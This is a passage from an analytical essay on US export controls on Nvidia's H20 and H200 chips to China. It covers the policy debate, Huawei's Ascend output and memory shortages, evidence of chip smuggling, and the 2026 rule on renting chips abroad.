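Somala does not name a source in his text for the 20% figure, though it matches the one in SemiAnalysis's November 2023 article. The institute cited both Somala and SemiAnalysis for H20 production, but Somala had taken his number from SemiAnalysis, so both citations rest on the same estimate.

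The Commerce Department's statement, Nvidia's account of the notice, and the committee's letters and report do not credit SemiAnalysis with the decision. The evidence that the firm influenced the decision is circumstantial. SemiAnalysis had been arguing since 2023 that the H20's memory made it valuable, and the government then wrote a requirement that covered the chip because of its memory. Supporters of such a requirement knew the firm's work, and at least one, the Institute for Progress, had proposed a bandwidth limit to the White House three weeks before the notice.

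The two documents that used SemiAnalysis most came too late to have persuaded anyone by 9 April, unless officials saw drafts. A July press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), said that the ban "closely followed" the committee's report, but the report came a week after the notice. The committee's announcement of the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), described the Trump administration as already working to close the loophole. The January letter preceded the decision, but it relied on Heim for the H20.

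Officials may have noticed the chip without SemiAnalysis. Heim said on ChinaTalk that many in the Biden administration had wanted to act on it, but they disagreed among themselves, had many interests to consider and ran out of time. The H20's published specifications also listed a higher memory bandwidth than the H100's. SemiAnalysis's early article may have helped draw attention to this, but none of these accounts says so.

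DeepSeek's success and the orders that followed explain the timing better. Nellis and Freifeld reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were buying more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's cheap models. heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025) adds that Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips, and that some of the new orders may have come from buyers who expected a ban. If so, the prospect of controls helped produce the $16 billion in orders that became public a week before the government acted.

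## The dispute over selling the H20 again

In July 2025, three months after the US government imposed the licence requirement, Nvidia announced that it would apply for licences to sell the H20 to China again, and the government indicated that it would grant them. In August, President Trump, who had asked for 20% of the proceeds in return, said that Nvidia would pay the government 15%. The decision divided people who agreed that the H20 was good at inference. Some opposed large sales, while SemiAnalysis accepted them but argued against selling China any better chip.

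### The case for selling

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in remarks that ChinaTalk reproduced, and said Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend AI chips, had a similar chip. He said he would not make a deal for Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, but might allow a version with its performance cut by 30–50%.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had two other reasons for allowing the sales. The chip historian Chris Miller, on ChinaTalk, paraphrased him as saying that China should become "addicted" to American AI technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for its software, CUDA, and would have to rework them for Huawei's chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Lutnick also said the United States had to resume chip sales to get China to resume its exports of rare earth minerals and magnets. If this exchange decided the matter, the H20's performance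 had little to do with it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, objected that Nvidia had never published the numbers behind this claim. He added that the restrictions had shrunk the market, so Huawei's larger share did not prove that it could meet all of the demand.

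The dispute also concerned Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The technology writer Ben Thompson thought China would be less likely to invade if it depended on those chips. Miller replied that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan are for phones and computers, and the AI controls do not affect them.

The argument about dependence holds only if Chinese companies would buy fewer domestic chips when they could get American ones. Heim doubted that they would, because the large cloud companies were already buying Ascends in case Washington cut them off again. Patel and colleagues wrote that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the export controls and would continue either way. They thought Chinese companies would use American chips only until domestic production caught up.

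### The case for a limit

Moolenaar objected to the sales in his July letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He thought the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers, not with the best American chips. He considered it far better than those Chinese chips, especially in memory. He feared that China would use the H20 to build free models and win users around the world, as DeepSeek had with R1.

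He proposed a "floating technical benchmark", under which the Commerce Department would allow chips slightly better than China's own and raise the limit as Chinese chips improved.

Heim agreed about the memory but thought the number of chips mattered more. He said on ChinaTalk that selling 200,000 H20s would be very different from selling a million, and that if he could ask for one thing, it would be a smaller quantity. He also warned about the H20E, which could probably reach 5 TB/s of bandwidth or more with newer HBM, without more compute. No published rule set a limit on bandwidth.

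SemiAnalysis took a position between Moolenaar's and the administration's. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell at least its existing stock of H20s and H20Es, several hundred thousand chips, and did not ask the government to stop it. They objected to the B30A, a China version of Blackwell that Nvidia hoped to sell. The B30A would have more than ten times the H20's compute and about half the performance of Nvidia's B300, possibly at half the price, so a Chinese company could match a B300 by buying two. They advised the government to allow better chips only once China could ship something competitive with the H20E "in significant volumes".

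Like Moolenaar, SemiAnalysis wanted to tie the export limit to what China could make, in volume as well as quality. But Moolenaar's benchmark would have excluded the H20 in 2025, while SemiAnalysis took the H20 and H20E as the starting point. Moolenaar would also have kept the limit slightly ahead of Chinese chips, whereas SemiAnalysis would have left it unchanged until those chips caught up.

Both proposals require officials to know how many chips China makes, and estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four. Officials would also have to choose what to measure, such as compute or memory speed. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had more compute than the H20 but slower memory, so it was better for training and worse for generating text one token at a time.

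### Could Huawei replace the H20?

Heim compared the 910C's memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s with the H20's 4.0 TB/s. By the reasoning in the worked example, an H20 serving one user would be up to 25% faster, a moderate advantage. Patel and colleagues thought the two chips were arguably "in the same league", although Nvidia's software was much better.

The dispute over how many chips Huawei could make was sharper. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Moolenaar and Heim both relied on this estimate, and Heim pointed out that a million H20s would be five times as many. Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 Ascend chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs.

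The two estimates may not count the same thing. SemiAnalysis included chips built from a stock of more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) that Huawei had obtained from TSMC in violation of the export controls, while Kessler may have meant only chips that Huawei could have made in China. On SemiAnalysis's figures, a million H20s would outnumber Huawei's shipments by only about a quarter, but would have nearly twice the combined memory bandwidth of Huawei's 910Cs.

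SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to collapse in 2026 because it would run short of HBM. It estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the December 2024 announcement of HBM controls and their enforcement. Once these stacks ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It thought Huawei could have made over 5 million chips with unlimited memory, because its supply of dies was no longer the main constraint.

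They were right about the shortage. In September 2026, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Its competitor Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. A week later, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume as late as 25 November, which suggests that even SemiAnalysis's low forecast for CXMT was too high.

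But Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM, from a source it did not name. SemiAnalysis had assumed that Huawei would have only CXMT's memory after the foreign stock ran out. None of these reports gives the number of Ascends Huawei made in 2026, so the forecast of 300,000 remains untested.

Meanwhile, Huawei closed the gap in memory speed:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Status |
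|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 3.2 | Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 |
| H20 | 4.0 | Licensed again from August 2025 |
| Ascend 950 | 4.0 | Huawei's 2026 generation |
| H20E | about 5 | Heim's estimate |
| Ascend 960DT | 9.6 | Planned for early 2027 |

The Ascend 950 figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which gives the 960DT's bandwidth and describes it as 2.4 times the 950's.

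Chinese developers have also started designing models for these chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware, and that trying to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of the company's next model. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei had software ready to run it on the first day. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) wrote in another SemiAnalysis article, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, that DeepSeek had designed the model partly for inference on Ascends.

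In August 2025, Trump's claim that Huawei had a similar chip was weak on memory. A year later, it was true of memory speed, but Huawei still could not make enough of the chips.

### China's refusal and the H200

The Chinese government responded to the renewed sales by first discouraging the country's large technology companies from buying the H20 and then blocking purchases. Supporters of the B30A took this as a reason to offer China a better chip.

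Patel and colleagues did not believe that Chinese companies had lost interest in the H20. They thought the refusal might be a mistake that Beijing would reverse as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM, or a bluff to get something more powerful.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about as much as the H20E, and 6.7 times the H20's compute. It therefore adds little for work limited by memory, which is the work SemiAnalysis had praised the H20 for. Its advantage is in prefill, large batches and training. Contrary to SemiAnalysis's advice, the government allowed H200 sales before any Chinese company could ship a match for the H20E in volume.

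The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 GB/s in memory bandwidth. Chips over either limit still face a presumption of denial. The H200 is below both limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. The bandwidth limit is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth and over four times the 1,400 GB/s at which chips had needed a licence since April 2025.

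By SemiAnalysis's figures, the B30A would fail because of its compute. Ten times the H20's processing performance is about 23,700. Half of a B300's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, well within the limit.

Other conditions in the rule suit the H200 better than the H20. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and Nvidia may ship to China at most half as many as it has shipped to American customers for domestic use. Read literally, these conditions would exclude the H20, which is sold only in China, from the more lenient review, although the rule also covers "less advanced chips" than the H200. In principle, the cap meets Heim's demand for a limit on quantity, but half the American sales of a popular chip can still be a large number.

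Kessler said that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This resembled Lutnick's earlier argument about dependence, and Beijing was again unwilling to cooperate. Two days before the rule took effect, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that in July more Chinese companies had US licences to buy the chip, but deliveries were still negligible.

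The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. This satisfies both governments' rules because Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but US export controls treat it as part of China.

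Those 20,000 chips have as much compute as about 134,000 H20s, but only as much memory bandwidth as 24,000. Even in compute, they equal only about a tenth of the 1.33 million H20s that Chinese companies were thought to have ordered in early 2025. Nvidia does not seem to expect to sell many more chips to China. Its 17 November outlook for the following quarter forecast $130 billion in revenue and assumed that none would come from selling data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

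SemiAnalysis's prediction that Beijing would give way has therefore mostly failed so far. The HBM shortage arrived, but the government let in only small batches of foreign chips. The bargaining theory fits the H200's approval in December 2025, but it doesn't explain why China then accepted so few. A simpler explanation is that Beijing is protecting Huawei and its domestic competitors. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, reported in July that Chinese buyers were moving their spending to domestic chips. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, described the two companies as set to dominate the market for AI servers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had expected Nvidia and AMD to have practically no competition in China once the foreign HBM ran out.

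Their claims about what Chinese companies wanted were better supported. Many of these companies have kept using Nvidia's chips by renting them abroad or buying them illegally. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, not counting models such as the H20 that Nvidia designed for the country. Shan and colleagues put the power use of a B200 at 2.17 kilowatts, including the data centre's overheads. If all the smuggled chips were B200s, there would be about 690,000 of them, and more if many were older models.

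Public trade data provide some evidence of smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped first, so a server that passes through Malaysia, for example, counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, but the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which points to AI servers.

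### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China, for instance by renting one in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipments.

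The rule applies to moving chips, not directly to renting them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined processing performance of 12 million across linked data centres, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

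BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer was American-owned. It formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced.

BIS did not carry over the bandwidth limit from its H200 rule, so the remote-access threshold counts only compute. A data centre with slower processors but plenty of fast memory could therefore do more inference for Chinese customers before reaching the threshold. The H20 itself appears to be outside the rule, which covers only chips that meet the general export thresholds.

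A week before the rule took effect, Patel and colleagues argued in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* against broad restrictions on renting. They were responding to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which the House of Representatives had already passed. They called themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" but thought that badly designed ones would hurt the United States.

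Their main argument was that the US keeps more control when the chips are outside China. American companies then earn the profits, and the US government can watch what Chinese developers are doing and cut them off almost instantly, which it cannot do with chips in China. They also pointed out that many American startups rely on open models and software from Chinese companies, and that American chipmakers depend on Chinese suppliers and engineers. They preferred something like the Diffusion Rule or the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment.

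This was largely consistent with their position in September 2025, when they called renting safer than selling because access could be withdrawn. They also acknowledged then that renting lets Chinese companies train advanced models, which is the main reason to restrict it. But they had moved closer to Lutnick on one point. They now listed China being "(even slightly) less motivated" to use its own chips as a benefit of renting, whereas in 2025 they had written that selling chips to China would not change its drive for self-sufficiency.

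By 4 December, Nanos and colleagues had concluded that the old arrangement would not return. They cited a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects.
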